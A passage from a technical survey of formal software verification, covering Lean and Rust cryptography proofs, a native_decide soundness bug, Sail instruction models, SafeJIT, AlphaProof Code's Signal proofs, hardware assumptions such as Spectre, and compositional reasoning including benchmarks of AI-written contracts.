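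Microsoft applies this method to SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the proofs cover the Rust code as engineers write it, and test versions of Windows already use the verified code for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Ho and colleagues report proofs for 16,680 lines of Rust, some of it experimental. People have to review 2,827 lines of specifications, while the whole Lean development is about 237,000 lines.

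One of the bugs they found was in code for FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A function was meant to compare two arrays, returning 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It combines all the differences into one 16-bit number d, which is 0 only for equal arrays. It then calculates d − 1 as a 32-bit number, shifts it right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8. If d is 0, the subtraction wraps around to a number with every bit set to 1, so the result is 255. But two long arrays of unrelated 16-bit numbers almost certainly differ somewhere in each of the 16 bits, which makes d 65,535. Shifting d − 1, or 65,534, by 8 bits also gives 255, so the function treats two very different arrays as equal. Shifting by 16 bits instead fixes the bug. FrodoKEM uses this comparison to reject tampered messages.

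The theorems are about the Lean functions, but Windows runs the program that the Rust compiler produces from the Rust code. If Aeneas translated some construct wrongly, the proof could hold for the Lean function but not for the Rust code. No theorem shows that the two versions match, so Charon and Aeneas belong to the trusted computing base. So does the Rust compiler, because it is not a verified compiler like CompCert. Ho and colleagues also trust their hand-written models of some library functions and special processor instructions.

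A libcrux axiom about one such instruction was wrong, so developers need to check these models. SymCrypt's developers wrote 122 of their 133 models as ordinary Rust functions, which they can run against the real instructions to compare results. The other 11 are axioms that people can only review. The proofs also don't cover timing. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, but a compiler can preserve every result and still introduce a delay that depends on the key. SymCrypt's developers therefore test the compiled binaries for such leaks.

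Cryspen's tool hax, which libcrux uses, also translates Rust. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues (*hax*) designed it to work with several provers, because different provers suit different tasks. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) analyses hax's 35 translation phases and argues that some distort details that matter for security. Kobeissi and Cryspen are in open dispute, but others have taken the criticism seriously. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) mention the criticism in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* and kept to simple functions for which they consider hax reliable.

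Klaus and colleagues also describe a more ordinary way for a proof to lose its connection to the program. Aeneas could not translate the general-purpose function `fold_matrix`, so they wrote a simpler one, `fold_step`, and verified that. They say the two are equivalent, which may well be true, but the theorem covers only `fold_step`. Whenever `fold_matrix` changes, someone has to judge whether the two functions are still equivalent.

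Translation can also go in the other direction. The developers of HACL* write and verify their code in F*, and a tool called KaRaMeL translates it into C. Bhargavan still lists KaRaMeL and the C compiler among the things HACL*'s users must trust, and says the proof does not hold unconditionally for the program they run.

### When the definition and the compiled code disagree

Programs written in Lean can be verified without translating them into another prover's language, but they still need a compiler. For speed, Lean replaces some definitions in its library with native code that should give the same results. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a case in which the results differed. The function involved extracts the part of a text between a start and an end position. For a one-byte range at an extremely large position, its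 definition gives the empty text, but the native code returned the whole original text.

This was more than an ordinary bug because Lean proofs can use compiled code. Some proofs involve so much calculation that the kernel would take very long to do it. The command `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it, and has Lean accept the answer as an axiom. Let s be the piece cut out of "a truly marvelous proof" at the enormous position. The contradiction takes three steps:

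1. By the definition, s = "".
2. By `native_decide`, s = "a truly marvelous proof".
3. Therefore "" = "a truly marvelous proof", which is false.

Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and the mismatch within five days. The kernel worked correctly, since both steps were valid given the axiom.

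In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. Most proofs need at most three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. For the false proof, the list had a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name. Such an entry means that the theorem also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime.

Members of the Lean community (2025) had found a similar contradiction involving arrays in December 2025, and one of them called `native_decide` "well-known to have soundness bugs". Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, does not allow it, but other serious projects use it. Ho and colleagues include it in SymCrypt's trusted base, together with `bv_decide`, a command that reasons about individual bits and also uses compiled code.

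A proof can sometimes avoid relying on compiled code. *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23* (Tomar, 2026) uses a huge computer search to prove that multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes at least 23 multiplications when all numbers are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The proof has two Lean versions. One runs its largest checks through `native_decide`, which adds an axiom for each check. In the other, the kernel does all the checking, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

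A clean list of axioms is good evidence about a theorem but not about how a program runs. Both lean-zip and CompCert4Lean run as compiled code, even where the kernel has checked every step of their proofs. If a verified Lean program had called the faulty function with a very large position, it would have received the whole text, although its theorem assumed an empty one, and its list of axioms would have looked normal. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk for the faster versions of functions they added by proving each one equal to the original definition. For the native code that comes with Lean, users have to rely on testing.

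## Can a proof start from the machine instructions themselves?

A team can prove a theorem directly about the compiled file rather than the source code. The proof then needs a formal semantics of the processor's instructions instead of one for C or Rust, and the compiler, assembler and linker are no longer part of the trusted computing base. If a compiler mistake violates the property being proved, the proof fails because the property is false of the compiled file.

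Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros after using it. Nothing reads those zeros, so an optimising compiler may delete the code that writes them, leaving the key in memory. CompCert's theorem allows this because it guarantees only that compilation preserves the program's inputs and outputs. A specification of the binary can require that the key be gone from memory, and a binary that still holds the key could not be proved to meet it.

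Machine code also has far less undefined behaviour than C. Signed addition that overflows is undefined in C, but a processor's add instruction wraps the result around. Someone proving a compiled binary search correct would therefore have to reason about addition that wraps around, rather than addition on unlimited integers.

The disadvantage is that the theorem covers only one file, whereas CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles. Rebuilding the file can break the proof even if the source has barely changed. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a verified JavaScript engine whose proofs refer to functions by name instead of by numerical address, so most of them still hold after relinking, unless the code inside a function has moved.

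### What an instruction-set model contains

Sail is a language for writing formal models of instruction sets. A Sail model defines a processor's registers, operating modes and memory access, and how the processor decodes and executes each instruction. The organisation responsible for RISC-V, an open instruction set, maintains an official Sail model of it.

Take the RISC-V instruction `addi x10, x10, 1`, which adds 1 to register 10. In memory it is the 32-bit number 00150513 in hexadecimal. In outline, the model executes it as follows:

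1. Read four bytes at the address in the program counter, after checking that the program may execute that memory.
2. Split the 32 bits into fields. They contain the code for `addi`, the source register 10, the destination register 10 and the 12-bit constant 1.
3. Extend the constant to 64 bits by copying its sign bit, add it to the contents of register 10, and drop any carry out of the top bit.
4. Write the result to register 10 and add 4 to the program counter.

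Each detail of the model matters. Compiled functions often begin with an instruction like `addi sp, sp, -16`, which reserves 16 bytes of stack by lowering the stack pointer. The instruction stores −16 in 12 bits, using the same bit pattern as unsigned 4,080. If the model left out the sign extension in step 3, its stack pointer would go up by 4,080 instead of down by 16, and no proof about the stack would apply to the real processor.

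The full model also handles interrupts, exceptions and memory protection, so executing one `addi` in it takes many small operations. Ebner therefore proves a lemma that summarises them. If the processor is in the expected mode and the bytes at address pc encode `addi rd, rs, imm`, then after one cycle

rd′ = (rs + signextend(imm)) mod 2⁶⁴ and pc′ = pc + 4

and the other general-purpose registers are unchanged. (Register 0 always holds zero, so writing to it has no effect.) The lemma holds for all registers and constants, and its proof takes 487 steps and about 25 seconds. The RISC-V proof needs 87 such lemmas, after which it no longer has to mention Sail. The x86-64 version needs 474, partly because x86 instructions do more. A single addition can read memory and set six status flags.

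### Testing the model against real chips

A Sail model is executable, so testers can run the same programs on an emulator built from it and on a chip, and compare the results. Sail's developers generated their Arm model from Arm's own machine-readable specification, which Arm tests with programs that it also uses to check processor designs. The x86-64 model has no such official origin, and according to Ebner, its developers worked from Intel's manual and the behaviour of real hardware.

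Testing covers only a small sample of possible inputs. Also, when an instruction set allows several behaviours, a chip shows only one of them. RISC-V, for example, lets a processor either carry out or refuse a four-byte read from an address that isn't a multiple of four. A model based on a chip that carries out the read would wrongly predict that it succeeds on chips that refuse it. Ebner's lemmas avoid this by requiring aligned addresses.

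A tool has to translate a Sail model before it can be used in Lean, and the translation can introduce errors. Sail's translator once omitted a pair of parentheses from a formula in the RISC-V model, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Ebner's scripts correct this error, and he hit ten more translator bugs when preparing the x86-64 model. The Ethereum Foundation lists both the Sail model and its translation to Lean among the things users must trust in its verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly.

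### Code that doesn't exist until the program runs

An instruction model is not enough for an ordinary program, because it also asks the operating system for memory and files. Ebner adds a model of a Linux process with twelve system calls. All except the two that end the process may fail with any error code, so the program has to handle every failure. The model represents a crash as a state with no next step. An illegal instruction, an access to forbidden memory and a malformed system call all lead to such a state. The theorem is then

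for every initial state s and every state c reachable from s, c has exited or c has a next step

The initial state includes the command line and all the files, so the theorem covers every JavaScript program a user could supply. For RISC-V, the theorem applies to the raw bytes of the executable file. For x86-64, a script extracts the code from the file, so users have to trust the script.

The theorem can also exclude stack exhaustion, the fault that crashed a Verdi server and that CompCert's model ignores. Each function's specification states how much stack the function needs. SafeJIT allows at most 20,000 nested JavaScript calls, and Ebner proves that its 64-megabyte stack is large enough for them.

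The harder problem is that SafeJIT generates machine code while it runs. Browsers do this with a *just-in-time compiler*, or JIT, to make web pages faster. If `a + b` has so far added only integers, the JIT generates a *guard* that checks the types, followed by a fast integer addition. When a guard fails, the program returns to a slower interpreter. The JIT leaves out guards it classifies as redundant, and attackers look for cases where the classification is wrong. If the generated code treats a number as an array without checking, it may read memory at an address that the attacker chose.

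Ebner divides the proof into two parts. He models the JIT as a Lean function and proves that the function generates safe code from any valid input. He then proves that the JIT in the binary writes exactly the code that the Lean function would. Ebner points out that starting from the binary removes the C compiler from the trusted base, but a compiler inside the binary, such as the JIT, still needs its own proof.

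SafeJIT supports only a small part of JavaScript, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it computes the right answers or ever finishes. An engine that exited immediately would also satisfy the theorem. The evidence that SafeJIT does useful work comes from tests. On four small benchmarks, its JIT code ran 2 to 25 times faster than its interpreter. AI agents wrote the 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks, under one researcher's guidance.

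Two bugs survived an earlier version of the proof because the model of the machine was too optimistic:

- **The instruction cache.** A RISC-V processor may keep old copies of instructions after a program writes new ones, so the program has to ask Linux to clear them. SafeJIT ignored the possibility that this request fails. The first model had no instruction cache, so the proof succeeded anyway.
- **Large addresses.** SafeJIT stores a pointer in the low 48 bits of a 64-bit value. The first model assumed that Linux places all memory below address 2³⁸, but on some machines addresses can reach almost 2⁵⁶. The address 2⁴⁸ + 4,096 would have lost its top part and become 4,096.

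A review by a second AI model found both wrong assumptions. After Ebner's agents corrected the formal model, the old proofs failed at the code that needed changing. In both cases the program and the formal model shared a mistake, as a program and its specification can.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger proof about machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of a compiled program that contains the unmodified code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The program uses AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set found in most phones. A separate public project, Signal Shot (Lean FRO, 2026), aims to verify Signal's Rust implementation, but a proof about the Rust source would still have to be carried over to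 the compiled program.

The compiled program is a *harness*, a small program that exercises the library. DeepMind's team and its AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of AArch64 instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. People and models together turned Signal's security goals into specifications, and experts reviewed each one. Other agents then wrote the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification, so an agent cannot succeed by proving something easier.

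The theorems concern two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake that gives two people a shared secret, even if one of them is offline and has only left public keys on a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties, which in informal terms are:

- *Handshake secrecy*: an attacker on the network doesn't learn the secret that the handshake produces.
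- *Authentication*: if Alice's program accepts a message as Bob's, it came from Bob.
- *Forward secrecy*: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: once an attacker has lost access to a device, later messages become secret again.

A simplified ratchet shows how the last two can work. Let H be a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The program replaces each key by its hash:

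k₁ = H(k₀), k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), …

An attacker who steals k₂ can calculate k₃ but not k₁, so earlier messages stay secret as long as the device has deleted the old keys. To protect later messages as well, the two devices regularly exchange new random values and mix the resulting secret into the chain. An attacker who no longer has access doesn't know this secret, so they cannot calculate the next key. As Libnanews notes, changing keys does not stop an intruder who remains on the device.

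Chaudhuri and colleagues proved security in two models of the attacker. In a *symbolic* model, encryption is perfect. The attacker can intercept, replay and recombine messages, but can decrypt one only with the right key. This is good for finding flaws in the order and content of messages. A *computational* model treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program, which may guess. Its theorems typically bound the chance of success by a sum:

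P(protocol broken) ≤ P(key exchange broken) + P(signature forged) + …

The terms on the right are assumptions, because nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. They differ in strength. According to Libnanews, PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its mutual authentication depends on a problem that such a computer might solve.

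The proofs also make assumptions about some of the code. Libnanews reports that contracts and assumptions replace the low-level cryptographic components in the proofs. A contract for an encryption routine could state that when the routine returns, the output buffer holds the correct ciphertext and the rest of memory is unchanged. The proof uses this statement wherever the program calls the routine. If the routine contained an arithmetic error, the theorem about the protocol would have a false premise.

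### What the 6.5 million lines contain

The paper reports that the development is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides these into about 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million about the binary. So roughly four-fifths of the lines are for showing that the machine code follows the specification.

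About 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, are trusted specifications and definitions of AArch64. People have to check these by reading them, which would take about 130 hours at 200 lines an hour. Press reports also say that the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, so some of them must be outside the trusted part.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that they spent most of their effort on the specifications, and conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". As a check, they put two old, fixed bugs back into the code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, since agents can also fail to prove true statements. The Indian Express'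 *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* describes this check as an analysis of older versions of Signal.

The two bugs served as mutants, and the specifications rejected both, so the theorems are not so weak that any program would satisfy them. But the team knew about these bugs beforehand, and two examples are too few to show how many other mistakes the specifications would miss. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified.

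### The parts of Signal outside the proof

The proof covers much less than Signal, although Tom's Hardware calls it "complete". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the harness handles one-to-one sessions and messaging and doesn't include all of libsignal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover group conversations. It also doesn't cover the rest of the mobile app, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* points out. An altered app could copy each message before encrypting it, and everything proved about libsignal would still be true.

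The proof removes the compiler from the trusted base for the harness, because the theorem is about the harness's own bytes. The Signal app on a phone is a different binary from a different build. Even where both come from the same source code, anyone who relies on the theorem for the phone has to assume that the app's build preserved the relevant behaviour, which puts the compiler back in the trusted base. ETV Bharat's statement that the proof reaches "the exact code running on devices" is therefore too strong. Supporting that claim would require a proof about the app's own binary or evidence that the two builds agree.

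Within these limits, the result is a large advance. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. The 2017 attack on WPA2 succeeded because WPA2's security proofs left out the step in which a phone installs a key. Such a step is harder to leave out of a proof about a binary, which has to account for every instruction on the paths it covers. However, someone still has to write a specification that installing the key twice would violate.

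### Proofs that include the processor

A theorem about machine code still assumes that the processor follows its instruction-set model. A few projects have proved this for the processor's design as well, which produces a chain:

behaviours(circuit running the program) ⊆ behaviours(model running the program) ⊆ S

If a program's proof and a circuit's proof use the same instruction-set model, and S refers only to the system's inputs and outputs, then nobody has to trust the model. Suppose the model defined `addi` wrongly. A verified circuit would execute `addi` in the same wrong way, and a program verified against that definition would still behave as S requires.

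The Texas company Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) published the first substantial chain of this kind in 1989. Its researchers verified a compiler for a small high-level language, an assembler for the Piton language, and the design of the FM8502 microprocessor down to logic gates. The theorems fitted together because each layer's proof used the definition of the layer below. Nobody manufactured the FM8502, but CLI later had a verified successor, the FM9001, manufactured and moved Piton to it.

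In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, to Silver, a processor they had designed and verified. Their theorem covers programs as substantial as the CakeML compiler itself and extends down to a circuit description in the hardware language Verilog. They ran the system on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can configure as a circuit, so they had to trust without proof the tools that turn Verilog into a configuration.

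Both projects designed their own simple instruction sets. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues instead used RISC-V, for a device that switches a light on or off when it receives a network packet. A single theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. It describes which exchanges the processor can have with attached devices, so a reader can understand what was proved without knowing the compiler or the instruction set.

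Their 2024 system is a small server that changes one bit of state, such as whether a garage door should be open, after receiving a message with valid public-key authentication. The theorem stops at the machine code this time, but it includes the elliptic-curve arithmetic and a fixed limit on memory use. It therefore goes deeper into the cryptographic code than AlphaProof Code does, but for a far simpler protocol. The server, which performs one task without an operating system, is also much smaller in scale than libsignal, which is production software that runs as a Linux process.

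### Below the instruction model

Most verified software runs on commercial processors whose designs have no public proof. seL4's developers publish a list of what their proofs assume, and, apart from the unverified assembly and startup code, it is mainly about hardware:

- The processor works as its manual describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations correctly. SafeJIT's instruction-cache bug was a failure of this kind.
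- The kernel's own memory accesses behave as in the model despite address translation. The developers prove conditions that should ensure this, but no machine-checked proof shows that they have listed all the conditions.
- Devices with direct memory access are absent, trusted or restricted by separate hardware.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model contains every channel through which information could flow.

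The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Their proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but the model doesn't represent time, so it can't express that an operation takes longer for one secret than for another.

Memory chips can also violate the first assumption. Reading one row of memory cells very many times can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer. In an instruction-set model, a read never changes memory. The contents of an address can therefore change even when a valid proof shows that the program never writes to it.

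Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018, uses behaviour that is normal for the processor but absent from the model. Consider this code, in which an attacker chooses i:

`if (i < n) y = b[64 * a[i]];`

Checking the condition may take a while, so the processor predicts that i is within bounds and continues. If i is too large, it reads a secret byte v from beyond the end of `a` and uses it to read position 64·v of `b`. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, but the part of `b` that it read is still in the cache. The attacker measures which part of `b` is now fast to read and so learns v.

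In the model, the processor evaluates the condition and skips the line, so the forbidden read never happens. A proof that the program stays within its arrays is correct about everything the model describes, but the real processor still leaks the secret. SafeJIT's theorem excludes such attacks, as do the theorems about most verified systems. Ebner notes that the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that changing the generated code could not fully contain Spectre. They turned to running different sites in separate processes.

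The model can include some of this behaviour. For example, each step can also record the address it reads and the branch it takes, including steps that follow a wrong guess. A proof would then have to show that two runs with different secrets leave the same record. For the code above, the record would contain the address 64·v, so the proof would fail. Even when a proof succeeds, the result applies to a real processor only if the processor leaks nothing beyond what the model records, and chip makers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to prove that.

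## How do proofs about separate parts combine?

The teams that proved one theorem covering both a program and its processor designed the layers to fit together. But in most systems, different people verify the parts at different times, often with different tools. Somebody then has to show that the theorems about the parts imply a theorem about the whole.

In the easiest case, one function passes its result to another, and their proofs combine if the first function's postcondition implies the second's precondition. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program where this implication fails. One function adds up the digits of a number, and the next accepts only non-negative input. The sum is never negative, but the first function's postcondition omits this fact. A verifier that checks one function at a time relies only on the postcondition, so it rejects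 the program even though both functions are correct.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Parts that run at the same time need more care, because each can affect the other at any moment. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part has an assumption about the others and a guarantee about itself. A first attempt at a rule is:

1. Each part keeps its guarantee if its assumption is true.
2. The other parts' guarantees imply each part's assumption.
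3. Therefore, every part keeps its guarantee.

Proofs about two parts, A and B, can be combined when only A depends on B. If B always meets its guarantee, and A meets its own whenever B does, then both guarantees hold. This rule is unsound when A and B depend on each other.

Suppose A controls a number x and always keeps it equal to y, while B controls y and always keeps it equal to x. Two theorems are then true:

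- For A: if y is never negative, x is never negative.
- For B: if x is never negative, y is never negative.

The rule implies that neither number is ever negative, but both could start at −1 and stay there. The two theorems would still be true, because the "if" part of each would be false.

The repair is to prove the guarantees one step at a time. Let xₙ and yₙ be the values after n steps. We now need three facts:

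- Start: x₀ ≥ 0 and y₀ ≥ 0.
- For A: if x and y were non-negative at every step from 0 to n, then xₙ₊₁ ≥ 0.
- For B: if x and y were non-negative at every step from 0 to n, then yₙ₊₁ ≥ 0.

By induction, both numbers stay non-negative forever. The argument is no longer circular, because each part relies only on what the other has already done.

If the numbers start at −1, the first condition fails, as it should. A and B would fail the other conditions even if both numbers started at 5. They keep the numbers equal, but nothing determines their next value, so both could jump to −7. Suppose instead that each part copies the other's *previous* value, so that xₙ₊₁ = yₙ and yₙ₊₁ = xₙ. If the numbers start at 5 and 3, all three conditions hold, and the numbers swap at each step.

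This repair works for *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. If the parts ever violate one, there is a first violation, and at that moment some part violated its guarantee although all the others had met theirs until then. The repair fails for *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Suppose A sends a message only after receiving one from B, and B only after receiving one from A. If either eventually sends a message, so does the other. But both can wait forever, and there is no first moment at which "eventually" fails.

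### A queue that two programs share

One form of this method, *rely-guarantee reasoning*, extends the Hoare triple to

{P, R} C {Q, G}

P and Q are still the precondition and postcondition. R, the *rely*, describes the steps other parts may take while C runs. G, the *guarantee*, describes the steps C itself may take. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, 2025) gives the condition for combining parts, which is that each part's rely must follow from the guarantees of all the other parts.

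LionsOS, an operating system made of separate components on top of the seL4 microkernel, offers a practical example. Tyler, Legnani and colleagues (2026), in *SMT-based Deductive Verification of Device Drivers using the Pancake-to-Viper Transpiler*, describe the queues through which its network driver exchanges data buffers with the rest of the system. In each queue, a producer adds buffers and a consumer removes them. Let *tail* count the buffers added so far and *head* the buffers removed, and suppose the queue has room for eight. The guarantees are roughly:

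- The producer never changes head. It only increases tail, to at most head + 8.
- The consumer never changes tail. It only increases head, to at most tail.

Suppose the producer reads head = 10 when tail = 17. The queue holds seven buffers, so there is room for one more. Before the producer adds it, the consumer removes three, and head becomes 13. The value the producer read is now out of date, but there is still room. The fact that there is room is *stable*, meaning that no step the other part may take can make it false. "The queue holds exactly seven buffers" is not stable, so the producer's proof must not depend on it.

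If the consumer could lower head to 9, the queue would be full and the producer would overwrite a buffer. The producer therefore depends on the consumer's guarantee, and the consumer likewise depends on the producer's. This circular dependence is harmless because each guarantee restricts single steps and the queue starts empty.

### How Igloo links a protocol to programs

Some important properties do not belong to any single part. For example, a protocol for choosing a leader among a group of servers must never produce two leaders. *Igloo* (Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues, 2020) connects a proof about such a protocol to separately verified programs.

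In their example, the servers form a ring and each has a unique number. Every server sends its number to the next one and forwards any number larger than its own. A server that receives its own number becomes the leader. If the ring is 3, 7, 5, then server 7 discards the 3, but servers 5 and 3 forward the 7, which returns to server 7. Igloo goes from this idea to verified code in six steps:

1. **State the goal.** In the first model, one event makes a server the leader, and it can happen only if no other server is leader. A short proof shows that there is never more than one.
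2. **Model the protocol.** The second model adds messages and a network that can lose, duplicate and reorder them. The proof shows that a number travelling round the ring is larger than those of all the servers it has passed, so only the largest can return to its owner. The second model therefore refines the first.
3. **Match the programming interface.** A single event for receiving, processing and forwarding a number becomes three. Each communication event now corresponds to one call to a network library.
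4. **Separate the parts.** The model splits into one model for each server and one for the network. A proof shows that, put back together, they allow exactly the same behaviour as before.
5. **Write the contracts.** Each server's model becomes a specification of which library calls its program may make, in what order and with what data.
6. **Verify the programs.** Ordinary program verifiers check the code against the contracts.

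Sprenger and colleagues carried out the first five steps in Isabelle. For the last, they used one verifier for Java and another for Python. The resulting programs elected leaders together on real networks. The argument has the form

behaviours(programs with real network) ⊆ behaviours(server models with network model) ⊆ R

where R is the set of histories with at most one leader. The first inclusion uses a composition theorem. If every part has only behaviours that its model allows, the combined system has only behaviours that the combined models allow.

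Igloo avoids the circularity problem because no server's proof assumes that the other servers behave well. Each program must follow its contract whatever messages arrive, and a separate proof about the model of the whole system shows that there is at most one leader. Igloo covers only safety properties, so it doesn't guarantee that the servers ever elect a leader.

Sprenger and colleagues list four things that users still have to trust:

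- The real environment does only what its model allows. This includes the network, the operating system, the hardware and any attackers.
- Somebody configured the programs correctly. If an administrator mistakenly arranged four servers as two rings of two, each ring would elect its own leader, although every program would be correct.
- Somebody correctly translated the contracts by hand from Isabelle's notation into those of the code verifiers.
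- The verification tools are sound and agree on what the contracts mean.

Later work could remove much of this list. A verified translator could replace the manual step, and a verified operating system could replace the assumption about the existing one. Checking the configuration is a separate task from proving the programs. But other environment assumptions, such as the model of the attacker, "cannot be eliminated through formal proofs". In Chapar, the real network duplicated a packet, which the model had excluded, and this caused a wrong answer.

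### Two proofs about one network driver

Drivers accounted for most of the vulnerabilities reported in Linux between 2018 and 2022, according to Tyler and colleagues. Their group at UNSW Sydney has verified a LionsOS driver for a common Ethernet device. The driver is written in Pancake, a simple C-like language, and two separate results support it.

The first result is a theorem, proved in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code Pancake's compiler produces behaves as the Pancake program prescribes. The second is a proof that the driver meets its specification. For this proof, a translator converts the driver and its annotations into Viper, a language designed for automatic verification, and solvers check the result.

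In 2025, Zhao reported proofs that the driver uses the device safely, preserves data and stays within its own memory. Tyler and colleagues have since proved more broadly that the driver follows the device's protocol, satisfies the queue contracts, passes every buffer on to the right place and does not leave buffers waiting when it could process them. The work exposed one violation of a queue contract and two bugs in the ordering of memory operations. An undergraduate with no experience of automated program verification did most of it in 11.5 working weeks. The driver and its queue library have 426 lines of code and needed about 1,500 lines of annotations.

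Ideally, the two results would form a chain:

behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(Pancake program) ⊆ S

The compiler theorem provides the first inclusion, but the Viper proof does not quite provide the second, because it is about the translator's output and nobody has proved that this output corresponds to the Pancake program as HOL4 defines it. The translator is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Tyler and colleagues are rewriting it in HOL4 and developing a formal semantics for Viper so that they can prove the correspondence.

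The driver's proof also assumes that the rest of LionsOS meets its obligations under the queue contracts. In *Evaluating programming languages for verified LionsOS components*, Shen reports moving more than 20 components, with over 5,500 lines of code, to Pancake. The verified compiler can now compile these components, but each still needs its own proof. Zhao plans to combine those proofs using rely-guarantee reasoning.

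### Different tools, logics and memory models

Joining such proofs is difficult because the tools describe the same program in different ways. For example, arithmetic in Pancake wraps around, while Viper's ordinary integers are unlimited. The translator therefore follows every operation on these integers with a check that the result fits in a machine word. If a check were missing, Viper could accept a driver with the same overflow bug as Java's binary search.

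The logics differ too. In Viper, a function may write to a memory location only if it holds full permission for that location, and passing a buffer to another component means passing on the permission. HOL4's definition of Pancake describes how a program executes and has no permissions. To connect the two, someone has to define what a permission means for an execution and prove that Viper's rules respect this meaning. Permissions also introduce a new risk, because annotations that accidentally grant more than full permission make the assumptions contradictory, and Viper can then prove anything. Tyler and colleagues guard against this by having the verifier raise an error whenever it can derive a contradiction.

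The hardest difference to notice is in the *memory model*, which defines when one component can observe another's writes. Wu (2026), in *Adding Memory Barriers to Pancake*, gives a short example of a driver sending data:

1. Write a description of the data to memory.
2. Execute a memory barrier.
3. Write 1 to the network device's "doorbell" register.

Some processors, including Arm's, can let the device observe the last write before the first. The device would then start work with an old description, which the barrier prevents. In a simpler model, where every processor and device observes all writes in order, the barrier has no effect, so a proof would succeed without it. A driver verified in that model could therefore lack the barrier and fail when combined with a separately verified device, even though each is correct under its own model.

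Tyler and colleagues account for this reordering with a model they wrote by hand in the annotations and Viper files, but they have not yet proved that it matches the hardware's memory model.

### Can AI models write contracts that fit together?

The digit-sum example comes from DafnyComp, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can write contracts for several functions at once. Xu and colleagues built it by joining two to five functions from Python programming exercises in a chain, so that each function's output became the next one's input. An AI model translated the chains into Dafny and revised them until the verifier accepted them. The researchers then deleted the functions' contracts and asked other models to restore them.

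In the final version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that models verified more than 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks. But on the chains, the best model succeeded on 2% within eight attempts, and most models succeeded on less than 1%. Another 100 programs, in which the functions call each other in more varied patterns, were also very hard.

In the first version, contracts that did not fit together were the most common problem, accounting for 39% of 900 failures. In another 22%, the code and its annotations contradicted each other.

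The comparison with single functions is not quite fair because the tasks differ. DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark, removes assertions and loop invariants, which help to prove a function correct, while DafnyComp removes the contracts themselves. Some of the fall may therefore come from the kind of annotation removed rather than the number of functions. Success also means only that Dafny accepts the program, so a restored contract could still be weaker than its users need.

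The first version tested models from 2024 and 2025 and attributed their failures to a fundamental limit of their architecture. Later results make that explanation hard to believe. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from nine Rust systems projects. OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved less than 1% of the DafnyComp chains, completed 17% of these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%. These results are only indirect evidence about composition, because the tasks do not require the same kind of contract as DafnyComp.

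Feedback from the verifier also makes an AI model much more likely to write code that passes verification. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write Java controllers, extracted formal models from the code, and returned every verification failure to the AI as a request for a correction. All 15 runs with feedback ended with verified code, including those for a robot with two controllers running in parallel, while none of the 30 runs without feedback did.

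The large proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence. In the SafeJIT proof, which AI agents wrote, the stack limits in the functions' specifications had to be consistent with one another.

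## How can a formal model be checked against the running system?

Often a team proves a design correct in a formal model, and programmers then write the deployed code separately. The argument is again a chain:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(model) ⊆ S

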